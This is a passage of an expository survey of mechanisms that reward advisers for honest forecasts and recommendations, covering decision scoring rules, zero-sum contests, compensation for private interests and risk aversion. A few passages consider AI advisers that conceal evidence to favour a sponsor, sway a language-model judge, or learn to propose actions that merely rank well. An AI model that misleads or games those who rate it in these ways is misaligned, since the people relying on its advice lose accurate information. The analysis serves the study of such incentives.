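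The simplest such mechanism gives every adviser a share of the result. If the informed adviser has a one-tenth share and reports a bad test result, the company takes Y and the adviser expects 0.04. If the adviser conceals the test result, the company takes X and the adviser gets nothing. So the company can pool the advisers' knowledge and achieve the 0.7 chance of success without knowing in advance which adviser is better informed.

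Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the advisers do more of the reasoning. Each adviser reports their own evidence and recommends an action for each combination of evidence the others might report. The principal looks up each adviser's recommendation for the evidence the others actually reported and takes the action with the most votes. The principal then pays each adviser using a decision scoring rule that would be proper for a single adviser.

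Honesty is always an equilibrium of this game, but there can be others. If two of three advisers always vote for X, the third can't change the decision. The guarantee is therefore weaker than Hudson's main theorem, which covers every equilibrium but requires the advisers to have the same beliefs.

Giving advisers a share of the result also works well when they must pay for their research. Oesterheld and Conitzer's worst-case argument for shares also applies when there are several advisers.

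#### Why other payments fail

Suppose all the advisers but one have reported honestly, and their reports leave some probability, however small, that the last adviser holds any given belief about the actions. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any truthful mechanism must then pay the last adviser according to a proper decision scoring rule. With the other reports fixed, this adviser is in the position of a single adviser, whose report can determine the action and who is paid only on that action's outcome.

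The results for one adviser therefore also apply here, including the limit on which parts of a forecast the principal can reward. No adviser may gain from failure, but in the example the zero-sum score gives the informed adviser 0.5, taken from the rival, when the company takes X and fails.

This is consistent with Hudson's theorem, which covers advisers who all have the same beliefs. In that case, the other advisers' honest reports reveal exactly what the last adviser believes, so Oesterheld and Conitzer's condition fails. It is also consistent with Chen and colleagues' results on random choice, because here the principal always takes the best action.

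A principal might also want to pay advisers for how much they change the principal's beliefs, as a market scoring rule does. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a mechanism for choosing actions can't in general reward advisers this way.

Suppose the company currently gives X a 0.5 chance of success and Y a 0.4 chance. An adviser might have evidence that confirms both figures, or evidence that X will fail but Y has a 0.5 chance. The second piece of evidence changes both forecasts and the decision, but the best action has an expected utility of 0.5 in either case. If both pieces of evidence also imply the same beliefs about what the other advisers know, the adviser must expect the same payment for reporting either. As with a single adviser, if one report paid more, the adviser would sometimes make it even when a slightly better action was available.

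A company that strictly rewards honesty must therefore expect to pay even an adviser whose information proves useless. Oesterheld and Conitzer address this by setting each adviser's reward before anyone reports, according to how much the company would pay to learn what that adviser knows. In the example, seeing the test result raises the company's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, so it is worth 0.2. The company can give the informed adviser shares in proportion to that value and give none to a rival who has nothing to add, although the rival then has no strict incentive to be honest. This scheme also encourages advisers to obtain useful information, but the company has to know who has access to which tests.

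The principal could instead reward each adviser for what their information adds to everyone else's. But if two advisers saw the same test result, neither would add anything, so neither would earn a reward.

#### Claims that nobody can overrule

The theorem doesn't apply if one adviser's claim determines the choice regardless of what the others report. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the first adviser has an even chance of learning which action is best and otherwise learns nothing. The second adviser always knows the outcome distribution of every action. If the first adviser names an action, the principal takes it, pays the first adviser in proportion to the result, and uses the quadratic rule to pay the second for forecasting the action's outcome. If the first adviser names no action, the principal follows the second adviser's recommendation and pays for it by a proper decision scoring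 rule.

When the first adviser names an action, the second can't change the decision, so the principal can safely reward the second for accuracy about the whole distribution. This is Oesterheld's division between recommender and forecaster, except that here the forecaster takes over when the recommender names no action. The first adviser should get the same share of the result even without naming an action, a condition Oesterheld and Conitzer don't mention. Otherwise an adviser who had learned nothing could gain by guessing.

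Most real cases are somewhere in between. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that advisers can usually rule out some absurd reports from the others, and that reports leaving everything open are unrealistic, but they still consider their theorem a useful model. A principal with many advisers could combine the two approaches. The principal would give most of them shares and pool their evidence to choose the action, then ask someone who had no part in the choice to forecast the result.

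*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets (2023)* proposes another way to pool information without randomising, for a principal who has an independent signal of the same kind as the advisers'. Suppose the company and each adviser run their own rough tests of project X, which has an even chance of success before any results are known. Each test comes out favourable with probability 0.7 if X would succeed and 0.2 if it would fail. An adviser whose own test was favourable will give a 0.59 probability that the company's was too, and one whose test was unfavourable will say 0.34. If the company keeps its own result secret until the forecasts are in, it can score them against that result even if it then chooses Y. The advisers therefore can't avoid being scored by steering the company away from X, but the company needs an independent test of every action it wants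 advice about.

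## Advisers who care about the decision or can sway the rating

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) drops an assumption behind all the mechanisms discussed so far, that advisers care only about what the principal pays them. It considers cases like that of an employee who forecasts demand for a new product that their own division would develop, or a hiring committee member who exaggerates the odds that one candidate will go elsewhere so that the committee makes its first offer to another.

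### Cancelling out a private benefit

In Boutilier's main example, the mayor of a small town can hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. The mayor asks the local weather forecaster how likely it is to rain. The forecaster is related to the owner of the hall and gets a kickback if the ceremony takes place there.

Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is at least 40%, pays the forecaster $1,000 times the quadratic score, and knows that the kickback is worth $100. The forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 30%. The last column shows the case where the mayor deducts $100 from the payment whenever the town rents the hall.

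| Report | Venue | Expected score payment | Total with kickback | Total with kickback and deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Park | $580 | $580 | $580 |
| 40% | Hall | $560 | $660 | $560 |

Without the deduction, the forecaster gives up $20 in expected score to gain $100, and would do so for any belief between about 18% and 40%. The deduction cancels the kickback, leaving only the quadratic score.

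Boutilier calls such a payment a *compensation rule*. Let $d(p)$ be the decision that follows from report $p$, and $b(d,o)$ the adviser's private benefit from decision $d$ and outcome $o$. The principal pays

$$C(p,o)=S(p,o)-b(d(p),o),$$

where $S$ is any proper scoring rule. The adviser's payment and private benefit then add up to $S(p,o)$. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form.

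Instead of deducting $100 when the hall is used, the mayor could pay the forecaster an extra $100 when the park is used. If that were the whole payment, the forecaster would end up with $100 whatever they reported, so they would have no reason to lie or to be accurate. Adding the quadratic score gives them a reason to be accurate.

The forecaster might also prefer to say nothing and hope that the mayor rents the hall anyway. Suppose the kickback were $700. A forecaster who believed the chance was 30% would expect $580 from reporting honestly, but would get $700 by keeping quiet if the mayor then rented the hall. The expected score payment can be as low as $500, so the mayor would have to add $200 to be sure of getting a forecast. Boutilier therefore advises principals to consult people whose interests match their own, whose stakes are small, or whose job requires them to report.

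#### When the principal is unsure of the adviser's interests

The mayor has to know what the forecaster gains from each venue in each kind of weather, but the forecaster needs to know much less about the mayor. The mayor can announce the scoring rule and promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from the venue the town uses, while keeping the 40% threshold secret.

Suppose the mayor knows each of these benefits only to within a range $\delta$ wide. Boutilier proves that the forecaster can then gain at most $2\delta$ by lying, or at most $\delta$ if the mayor always uses the same point in the range, such as the midpoint. If the ranges are $40 wide and the mayor uses midpoints, the forecaster can gain at most $40 by lying.

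Reporting a probability that differs by $x$ from their belief costs the forecaster $2{,}000x^2$ dollars in expected score, so they lose money by lying by more than about 14 percentage points. They can therefore profit from changing the venue only when they believe the chance of rain is within 14 points of the threshold, where the wrong venue does the mayor least harm. Paying four times as much for accuracy would halve the 14-point limit. Boutilier points out that the penalty for inaccuracy has to be steep only near the threshold, which could save the mayor money.

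Boutilier also suggests that a principal who chooses partly at random could restore full honesty if the scoring rule is curved enough. Suppose the probability of renting the hall rises evenly from zero at a forecast of 30% to one at 50%. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster would still lie. The expected loss from a lie grows with the square of its size, while the gain grows in proportion to its size, so a small enough lie is always worthwhile. A forecaster with $40 to gain would exaggerate by 5 points.

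The mayor can't simply ask the forecaster about the kickback. Boutilier reports preliminary results with Sandholm suggesting that a principal who always takes the best action can't, in general, get an adviser to report both their forecast and their interests honestly.

#### What the deduction leaves unsolved

The choice of venue doesn't affect whether it rains, and the mayor sees the weather whichever venue is chosen. Boutilier's model therefore leaves out the problem Othman and Sandholm found, that nobody tests the forecasts for actions not taken. Della Penna lists compensation rules among the ways around Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result, but a compensation rule isn't enough by itself.

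A principal can, however, add the deduction to a mechanism that rewards honest advice. If a company pays an adviser a share of the result minus the adviser's private benefit, the adviser's total, counting both payment and benefit, equals the share. The deduction also works with the zero-sum score, where the advisers' totals still add up to zero although the payments alone no longer do.

Boutilier finds that in a market, the principal generally has to subsidise every trader who has an interest in the decision, even if they all have the same interest, so the cost grows with the number of traders.

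### Rivals with opposing interests

A principal who doesn't know the advisers' interests may be able to make them compete with each other. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who consults AI models made or sponsored by drug companies and pays nothing for accuracy. Each company wants patients to get effective treatment, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

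Suppose two drugs, X and Y, are each better for half the patients. The better drug gives a patient a benefit of 0.6 and the other gives 0.3. Each company values the patient's benefit, plus 0.4 if the doctor prescribes its drug.

| What the doctor prescribes | Value to the doctor | Value to company X | Value to company Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| The better drug for each patient | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

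If both models conceal the evidence and the doctor always prescribes X, company Y gains by having its model reveal which drug is better, so it is not an equilibrium for both models to conceal the evidence. The average of the two companies' values is always the doctor's value plus 0.2, so any change that helps the doctor must help at least one company.

Collina and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that some weighted average of the advisers' utility functions, plus a constant, is always within $\varepsilon$ of the principal's utility, and that any one adviser could show the principal the best action by being open. Then in every equilibrium the principal does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than with an adviser who shared the principal's aims completely. The proof considers what happens if one adviser switches to being fully open. The outcome is the same whichever adviser switches, and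 in equilibrium none of them gains by it. The weighted average of their utilities therefore doesn't rise, and since the principal's utility is always within $\varepsilon$ of that average plus the constant, it can rise by at most $2\varepsilon$.

The guarantee weakens if one of the options has no sponsor. Suppose a third treatment, Z, is unsponsored and would give some patients 0.1 more than either drug. The doctor currently splits these patients evenly between X and Y. A company that revealed Z's advantage in its model would gain 0.1 per patient from the better treatment but lose 0.2 from lost sales, so neither company reveals it. The average of the companies' values now favours X and Y over Z by 0.2, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the theorem guarantees only that the doctor loses no more than 0.2.

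The theorem also assumes that all the advisers know the same things and that each commits in advance to a way of answering that the principal understands. Collina and colleagues argue that a company makes such a commitment when it releases a fixed model. A human adviser would find this much harder.

Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition on utilities is realistic by comparing language models' answers with a target on ethical judgements, film ratings and opinion surveys. In each case, the best weighted mixture of models matched the target better than any single model. In the ethics test, the target was a model with a particular prompt, and the other "models" used reworded versions of that prompt. Errors from rewording tend to cancel out, so this test is weak evidence about biases that all models share.

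### Advisers who dislike risk

Even an adviser with no interest in the decision may misreport to reduce risk. Suppose an adviser believes that an event has probability 0.8 and reports $r$, and the principal pays $1-(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $1-r^2$ if it doesn't. A risk-neutral adviser reports 0.8, but one whose utility is the square root of the payment does best by reporting about 0.74. Moving the report towards 0.5 brings the two payments closer together and only slightly lowers the average payment.

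*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) avoids this by rewarding the adviser with a chance of winning a fixed prize. The adviser reports a probability $r$, and the principal computes the squared error, which is $(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $r^2$ if it doesn't. The principal then draws a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the adviser wins the prize if the error is smaller than that number. An error of 0.04 therefore gives a 96% chance of winning.

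An adviser who believes 0.8 and reports it wins with probability

$$0.8\times0.96+0.2\times0.36=0.84,$$

while a report of 0.74 lowers this to 0.836. There are only two possible payments, so anyone who prefers the prize to the alternative wants the highest chance of winning it, however they feel about risk. The same argument covers many people who don't maximise expected utility, as long as they prefer a higher chance of the prize to a lower one.

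The evidence that people respond as the theory predicts is mixed. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2010), an earlier version of the paper, cites an experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink in which lottery payments failed to make people risk-neutral and did worse than money. In Hossain and Okui's first experiment, 153 students at Hokkaido University predicted the colour of a ball drawn from an urn whose contents they knew. Their reports were closer to the true probabilities under the prize method than under the quadratic rule. In the second experiment, 62 students in Hong Kong estimated a company's earnings from ten analysts' forecasts, and the two methods performed equally well.

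Chambers, Healy and Lambert's *Dual Scoring* offers an alternative without lotteries. If the adviser's risk aversion has a known upper limit, its scoring rule limits how far any report can be from the truth.

#### Risk in a zero-sum contest

Hudson's contest is zero-sum in money, but not in utility if advisers are risk-averse, since they mind losing $100 more than they enjoy winning $100. Full honesty is still an equilibrium, because advisers who make the same forecasts owe each other nothing, and one who misreports takes on risk and loses money on average.

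But the guarantee that every equilibrium leads to the best action no longer holds. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4, and two advisers both report 0.35 for A and 0.4 for B. The principal takes B. To get A taken, one of the advisers must report more than 0.4 for it. The most cautious such report is just above 0.4, and it gives the adviser an even chance of gaining about 0.125 or losing about 0.075 in score. If each unit of score is worth $100,000, that means winning $12,500 or losing $7,500. An adviser who is risk-averse enough to refuse this bet would also refuse the larger bet of reporting the full 0.5. If both advisers are this risk-averse, neither corrects the false report about A, and the principal still takes B.

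Payment in chances of a prize repairs this too. With two advisers and the quadratic rule, the zero-sum score always lies between −2 and 2. The principal can offer one prize and give each adviser a chance of winning it equal to

$$\frac12+\frac{\text{score}}{4}.$$

The two chances add up to one, so one adviser always wins. An adviser who reports 0.5 for A raises their chance of winning from 50% to about 51%, and wants to do so whatever their attitude to risk. Hudson's proof applies again, because each adviser now cares only about the average score. The advisers don't have to value the prize equally. The logarithmic rule doesn't work here, because its scores have no lower limit.

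Hossain and Okui point out that their method, which pays for accuracy with a chance of winning a prize, fails if the forecaster has a personal stake in the event. They cite Karni and Safra's proof that no scoring rule can work in that case unless the elicitor knows the forecaster's utility function. But the mayor could deduct the $100 kickback in cash and pay for accuracy with a chance of winning $1,000. The forecaster would then end up with either $1,000 or nothing, and would report honestly. If the benefit were a relative's gratitude, the mayor would also have to know how much money it was worth to the forecaster.

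### Swaying the judge

Paying an adviser by result assumes that the principal's rating reflects how good the outcome was. Hudson objects that an outcome may change the principal's values or ability to report honestly.

For example, suppose a company pays an adviser a tenth of its own rating of the result. The present managers would rate the result of project A at 0.7 and that of project B at 0.4, but B would bring in new managers who would rate its result at 0.9. The adviser therefore recommends B. If the present managers had instead compared honest forecasts of the two projects, they could have foreseen the change and rejected B.

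Comparing forecasts beforehand therefore protects the principal's present values, but not the record of what happened, which any accuracy score depends on. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25, but B would put its own team in charge of the accounts, and that team would record every failure as a success. Advisers competing under the zero-sum score do best by forecasting what the accounts will show, which for B is certain success. The company therefore chooses B, even though neither adviser gains by steering it there.

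In discussing Hudson's proposal, Caspar Oesterheld argued that people judge a single outcome much better than a whole distribution of outcomes, because realistic distributions are enormous and people make systematic mistakes about risk. A principal who ranks forecasts may therefore reward actions whose forecasts merely look good.

Suppose project X makes $1 million with probability 99.9% and otherwise loses $2 billion, while project Y makes $500,000 for certain. X loses about $1 million on average, but a board that overlooks the 0.1% will prefer it. Two honest forecasters in Hudson's contest would describe X correctly, and the board would still choose it. An adviser paid a share of the result would recommend Y, because the adviser would also bear a share of any loss. This works only if the company can collect the adviser's part of a $2 billion loss.

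In Hudson's model, neither forecaster gains when the board takes X, so the contest gives them no incentive to make X look attractive. Pressure to do so would come from outside the contest, for instance if developers used the forecasts to train an AI system to propose actions. The system would learn to propose whatever the judges ranked highly, including actions like X.

### How much influence honest advice can survive

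Della Penna studies paid advice in ordinary language and combines an adviser's interest in the decision and influence over the rating in one inequality. In one example, a customer wants to move a software system, and several providers submit reports with plans and predictions. If the same language model reads the reports, picks a provider and later judges whether the work succeeded, a persuasive report may improve its author's rating. The report is supposed to influence the choice of provider, but not the rating that determines the provider's pay.

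The inequality compares these quantities:

- The *margin* $m$ is the least that an adviser would lose in expected payment by misreporting, if the rating didn't depend on the adviser's own report.
- The *decision interest* $D$ is the most that the adviser could gain privately by changing the decision.
- The *sensitivity* $L$ is how much the payment can vary with the rating. If the payment for a given report ranges from 0 to 1, $L$ is 1.
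- The *leakage* $\varepsilon$ is how far the actual rating departs from a *reference rating*, produced without the adviser's report once the decision is fixed. If the reference method would pass a piece of work with probability 0.50 and the actual method passes it with probability 0.54, the leakage is 0.04.

Della Penna proves that honest advice is the adviser's best strategy if

$$m>D+2L\varepsilon.$$

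The factor of two appears because leakage can lower an honest adviser's expected payment by up to $L\varepsilon$ and raise a dishonest one's by up to the same amount.

Suppose the margin is 0.2, the sensitivity is 1 and the decision interest is 0.3. The principal can multiply all payments by a stake $c$, which changes the margin to $0.2c$ and the sensitivity to $c$ but leaves the decision interest at 0.3.

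| Leakage | Stake | Margin | Decision interest plus leakage term | Honesty guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.08 = 0.38 | No |
| 0.04 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.24 = 0.54 | Yes |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.24 = 0.54 | No |
| 0.12 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.72 = 1.02 | No |
| 0.12 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.3 + 2.40 = 2.70 | No |

With a leakage of 0.04, any stake above 2.5 is enough to elicit honest advice, but with a leakage of 0.12, no stake is enough, and raising the stake increases the shortfall. A private interest is a fixed amount, which the principal can outweigh with a larger stake. The reward for influencing the rating comes out of the principal's payments, so it grows as fast as they do.

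A simple case shows that the bound can't be improved. An adviser predicts whether some work will pass and earns 1 for a correct prediction. A fair judge would pass the work half the time, but the actual judge is lenient and passes it 62% of the time. Predicting a pass earns 0.62 on average and predicting a failure earns 0.38, a difference of 0.24, or twice the leakage. The adviser exploits a known bias here without influencing the judge. If the judge were lenient only towards reports that predicted a pass, the difference would be 0.12.

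Outbidding also fails if the adviser's private interest grows with the principal's budget, as it might for a supplier hoping to win a larger contract.

If money can't solve the problem, the principal can reduce the leakage. One way is to use the reference rating at random, for example by having an outside auditor judge some of the work without seeing the adviser's report. If the reference rating is used with probability $p$, the leakage falls to $(1-p)\varepsilon$. In the case with a leakage of 0.12 and a stake of 3, auditing more than 58% of the work is enough. At a stake of 10, 29% is enough, because a higher stake helps again once the leakage is low enough. The adviser's report must not affect the chance of an audit, or the adviser will lie where audits are rare.

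The inequality suits advice with a few distinct options better than numerical forecasts. Under a smooth rule such as the quadratic one, a tiny misreport barely lowers the adviser's expected score, so the smallest possible loss from lying is zero and the inequality can never hold. Della Penna's proof still limits the size of the lie. The quadratic score has a sensitivity of up to 2, so a leakage of 0.01 can gain the adviser 0.04. A forecast that is off by $x$ lowers the expected score by $2x^2$, so lies of more than 0.14 don't benefit the adviser, but smaller ones might.

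The margin can also shrink when there are many advisers. Suppose 21 advisers each run a test that is right 80% of the time, and the company follows the majority and gives every adviser a share of the result. One false report changes the decision only if the other 20 advisers are evenly split, which happens about one time in 500. Each adviser therefore gains so little from reporting honestly that a small bribe would be enough to buy a false report. Della Penna instead proposes paying each adviser for agreeing with the majority of the others. An honest adviser agrees about 80% of the time and a lying one about 20%, so the margin is about 0.6 for a payment of 1. This requires the others to be honest, since advisers who all agreed to give the same answer would also collect the full payment.

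## What each mechanism needs to know of the principal's utility function

In 2023, Hudson and Caspar Oesterheld debated whether the zero-sum contest has any advantage over older ways of rewarding advice. Oesterheld pointed out that dividing the work between a recommender and a forecaster also gives the principal a good decision and an honest forecast. Hudson replied that the principal must then specify a utility function to reward the recommender, whereas the contest rewards only accuracy. He added that anyone who could specify their utility function properly could train an AI to maximise it instead of using forecasts.

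### Choosing first and rating afterwards

Oesterheld answered with a procedure that needs only one adviser:

1. The adviser forecasts the outcome of every action.
2. The principal compares the forecasts and takes the action they like best.
3. The principal rates the outcome that occurs.
4. The principal pays the adviser by a proper decision scoring rule, which compares the rating with the expected utility of the forecast.

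Under payment by result, nobody writes down a utility function before the advice is given. Oesterheld concluded that this mechanism requires less knowledge of the principal's utility function than Hudson supposed, because the principal only has to give out rewards afterwards.

A plain share requires only one rating. Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that, apart from edge cases, a proper decision scoring rule must pay the same amount after any two outcomes with the same utility, so the payment can depend on the outcome only through its rating.

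Step 4 is more demanding if the payment also depends on the forecast. Suppose the principal takes B, and the forecast for B gives the good outcome probability 0.25, the middling one 0.5 and the bad one 0.25. The forecast's expected utility is $0.25+0.5m$, so the principal has to settle on a value for $m$ even if the good outcome occurs. A realistic forecast might give some probability to thousands of outcomes, and the principal would have to assign a utility to each, though only after hearing the advice and only for the action taken.

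The adviser could state the expected rating instead, but would then have to know what the principal values. Alternatively, the principal could draw two imaginary outcomes at random from the forecast and rate them along with the real one. If the imaginary outcomes get ratings of $y_1$ and $y_2$ and the real one gets $y$, the principal pays

$$y_1y-\tfrac12 y_1y_2.$$

Because the draws are independent, this averages $\hat\mu y-\hat\mu^2/2$ for a forecast with expected utility $\hat\mu$. That is the simplest rule for selling shares at rising prices, and three ratings are then enough.

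Hudson's point about training an AI directly also extends to ratings. Someone who can rate outcomes well could reward an AI for acting and skip the forecasts. But the AI would have to act before anyone could rate the result, while a principal who reads an honest forecast can reject a disastrous action beforehand. This is a good reason to keep the forecasts, though it supports Oesterheld's procedure as much as the contest.

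### Who does the choosing

Hudson also argued that it is safer for a person to choose after seeing the likely outcomes than to let a stated utility function in effect choose for them. Any function that people write down leaves things out, and a search for the action with the highest stated utility tends to find the actions for which the omissions matter most. Hudson argued that a person comparing forecasts isn't pushing in any particular direction, and so is less likely to overlook something bad.

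Oesterheld granted for the sake of argument that this is desirable, but replied that the principal chooses between forecasts in both procedures, so this is no reason to prefer the contest. Oesterheld also replied that people judge single outcomes better than whole distributions. Suppose twenty yes-or-no questions describe everything the principal cares about. To rate what happened, the principal looks at twenty answers. To compare two full forecasts, the principal has to weigh the probabilities that each gives to about a million possible combinations of answers, or trust somebody's summary.

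These two replies don't fit together well, because payment by result can leave the choice to the principal or spare them from comparing forecasts, but not both. In Oesterheld's own procedure, the principal ranks the forecasts in step 2, exactly as in the contest, and then also has to rate the outcome. The principal can avoid the ranking only by following a recommendation, and then they are no longer choosing between forecasts.

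Hudson's claim that a person doesn't push in any direction is also doubtful when there are many options. Suppose the true values of the actions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the principal's impression of each is off by an independent error of the same typical size. With two actions, the one that looks better is worse than it looks by 0.4 on average. With a thousand, the best-looking one is worse than it looks by 2.3. The principal is then selecting partly for their own mistakes, just as maximizing a stated function selects partly for that function's errors. The search is still worthwhile in this model, because the chosen action is also 2.3 better than a typical one, but it might not be if the principal's mistakes were occasionally enormous.

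### When the rating disagrees with the choice

Oesterheld claims that the principal does the choosing in both procedures. This assumes that the principal's later rating agrees with the preferences behind the choice. Suppose the principal thinks that $m$ is 0.7 when comparing the forecasts. B then has an expected utility of 0.6 and A has 0.5, so the principal prefers B. But the adviser knows that the principal will rate the middling outcome at only 0.3 if it occurs. B's expected rating is therefore 0.4, while A's is still 0.5.

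The principal pays $\hat\mu y-\hat\mu^2/2$, where $\hat\mu$ is the expected utility of the forecast for the action taken, calculated with $m=0.7$.

| Adviser's reports | Principal takes | $\hat\mu$ | Expected rating | Adviser's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest about A and B | B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Honest about A, but B is sure to end badly | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| A is sure to end badly, and B is worth 0.4 | B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

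The adviser does best by claiming that B is sure to end badly, which more than doubles the expected payment. The principal compares the forecasts, prefers A and takes it, so the claim about B is never tested. A plain share of one tenth creates the same incentive, with an expected payment of 0.05 for this lie and 0.04 for honesty.

If $\nu$ is the expected rating of the action taken, the adviser expects

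$$\hat\mu\nu-\frac{\hat\mu^2}{2}=\frac{\nu^2}{2}-\frac{(\hat\mu-\nu)^2}{2}.$$

So the adviser wants the principal to take the action with the highest expected rating, and wants its forecast to make that action look worth exactly that rating. A small disagreement can distort the forecast without changing the decision. If the principal will rate the middling outcome at 0.55, B has an expected rating of 0.525, so the adviser still prefers it to A but gains slightly by making it look worth 0.525 instead of 0.6.

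Some disagreements don't affect the choice. Random errors in the rating average out, because the payment is proportional to the rating once the forecast is fixed. If the principal is in a bad mood and rates everything 0.1 lower, the adviser still prefers the same action. The adviser's preference can change when the ratings shift in favour of one action's outcomes over another's.

In the zero-sum contest, two honest advisers both score zero if the principal takes B, whatever the principal later thinks of the middling outcome. The score uses only the forecasts and a record of which outcome occurred. An adviser who claims that B is sure to end badly can't prevent the principal from taking it, because the rival's honest forecast still makes it look best. Under the quadratic rule, the liar expects to score

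$$-(0.25^2+0.5^2+0.75^2)=-0.875.$$

The principal's choice has no such protection. In the contest the principal takes B, and if 0.3 is the sounder estimate of $m$, A would have been better:

| | Action taken | Expected utility if $m=0.7$ | Expected utility if $m=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum contest | B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Payment by result | A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The better mechanism for the principal depends on whether their judgement is more trustworthy before or after the outcome. Someone who has experienced the middling outcome may understand it better than someone who only imagined it, and in that case the dishonest adviser left the principal better off. The earlier judgement is more trustworthy in the cases that worry Hudson, where the outcome changes the principal's values or ability to report honestly, and Oesterheld's procedure doesn't help in those cases.

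#### The list of outcomes

The contest requires the principal to have a list of outcomes for the advisers to forecast, and the list has to include whatever the principal cares about. Neither side of the debate mentioned this requirement.

Suppose a company asks only whether each project will make a profit. Project X certainly will, but has a 0.3 chance of poisoning the neighbours' wells. Project Y makes a profit with probability 0.8 and harms nobody. Honest competitors report 1 for X and 0.8 for Y, so the company takes X. Now suppose the company instead pays an adviser for a recommendation according to how it rates the result. It would rate a clean profit 1, a loss 0 and a profit with poisoned wells −1. X has an expected rating of $0.7-0.3=0.4$ and Y of 0.8, so an adviser who foresees the danger recommends Y. The company has to consider the wells only if they are poisoned.

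Under a symmetric scoring rule, the principal must therefore still say which differences between outcomes matter, but need not say in advance which outcomes are good. This requires less than specifying a utility function. Using free-form descriptions of the outcomes could reduce the requirement further, though somebody would then have to score those descriptions.

### An adviser who doesn't know what the principal wants

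Oesterheld remarked that if the adviser in the one-adviser procedure has no idea what the principal's utility function is, the payment strictly rewards honesty about the whole distribution of outcomes for every action. This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's limit on what a proper rule can reward, which applies to an adviser who knows the principal's utility for each outcome and can therefore find false forecasts with the right expected utility.

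Suppose again that the adviser reports probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 for B's good, middling and bad outcomes, but believes they are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. As before, this lie costs nothing if the adviser knows that $m$ is 0.5. Now suppose the adviser thinks $m$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The honest forecast makes B look worth $0.25+0.5m$ and the false one makes it look worth $0.4+0.2m$. Both are above 0.5 exactly when $m$ is, so the lie never changes the principal's choice. But whenever the principal takes B, the adviser loses

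$$\frac{(0.15-0.3m)^2}{2}=0.045\,(m-0.5)^2.$$

The lie, which previously carried no penalty, now loses the adviser about 0.002 on average over all values of $m$, including those for which the principal takes A. This is only around 1% of the roughly 0.16 that an honest adviser expects.

The general argument is similar. Because the rule is proper, no report has higher expected utility than the honest one, whatever the utility function is. A false forecast ties with the honest one only for special utility functions, and a slight change in the value of one outcome is usually enough to make the false forecast worse. So if the adviser considers a continuous range of utility functions possible, and an action is best for some part of that range, lying about that action lowers expected utility on average over the range.

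A plain share doesn't have this effect, because the lie about B never changes the choice, and only the choice affects the adviser's pay. To get honest distributions, the principal has to base the payment on the forecast's expected utility, which means valuing all its outcomes or at least a random sample of them. A principal who wants to give only one rating therefore can't ensure honest distributions.

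#### Actions that nobody would choose

Oesterheld goes too far in remarking that the adviser will be honest about *every* action. Suppose the only outcomes are success and failure, and actions A, B and C succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05. A principal who wants success takes A, and one who wants failure takes C. No utility function makes B the best choice, so an adviser who knows nothing about the principal can still report 0.3 or 0.1 for B without losing anything. The same is true whenever an action's distribution is a mixture of those of other actions, because its expected utility is then an average of theirs.

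The adviser has a reason to be honest about C only if the principal might want to fail. Real advisers know that companies prefer profits to losses and that most people would rather live than die, so they can misreport an action that no plausible principal would choose, as long as they don't make it look attractive. Keeping preferences secret over many decisions is also difficult, since each choice reveals something about them. It would be harder still if the adviser were an AI model that had learned from huge amounts of human writing.

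Oesterheld suspected that the same benefit would appear in Hudson's contest, and it does, with the same gaps. Against an honest rival, the false forecast for B's three outcomes lowers an adviser's quadratic score by 0.135 whenever the principal takes B, whatever $m$ is. An adviser who is unsure whether the principal will take A or B therefore has a reason to be honest about both. The contest gives advisers a reason to be honest about the action taken even without the secrecy.

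#### A known gap between the actions

Boeken and colleagues show how to elicit the whole outcome distribution for the best action from one adviser who knows the utility function. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the principal knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some $\Delta$. The principal pays the adviser the utility obtained plus $\Delta$ times a strictly proper accuracy score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Steering the principal to a worse action lowers the utility part of the adviser's expected payment by more than $\Delta$ and raises the accuracy part by at most $\Delta$, so the adviser wants the principal to take the best action and forecasts its outcome honestly.

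This assumption rules out the actions of nearly equal value that Oesterheld and Conitzer compare in their proof. Boeken and colleagues think the assumption is plausible for high-stakes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to perform a risky operation.

Suppose $\Delta=0.15$ and the score is a rescaled quadratic. If $m$ is 0.9, B is better than A by 0.2, and the adviser expects a payment of 0.80 if the principal takes B and 0.61 if the principal takes A. If $m$ is 0.51, B is better by only 0.005, and the adviser prefers A (0.6125) to B (0.6081) because A is easier to forecast. Following this advice loses the principal 0.005, and no such mistake can lose them more than $\Delta$. So a principal who doesn't know the gap between the actions can still use this payment, by setting $\Delta$ to the largest loss they would accept for an honest forecast.

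### Ice cream and mud

Even in a zero-sum contest, the advisers have to think about what the principal wants. In Oesterheld's example, the principal chooses between chocolate ice cream, strawberry ice cream and mud. The advisers know that the principal won't choose mud, so nobody will test their forecasts for it, and they have little reason to work out what eating it would be like.

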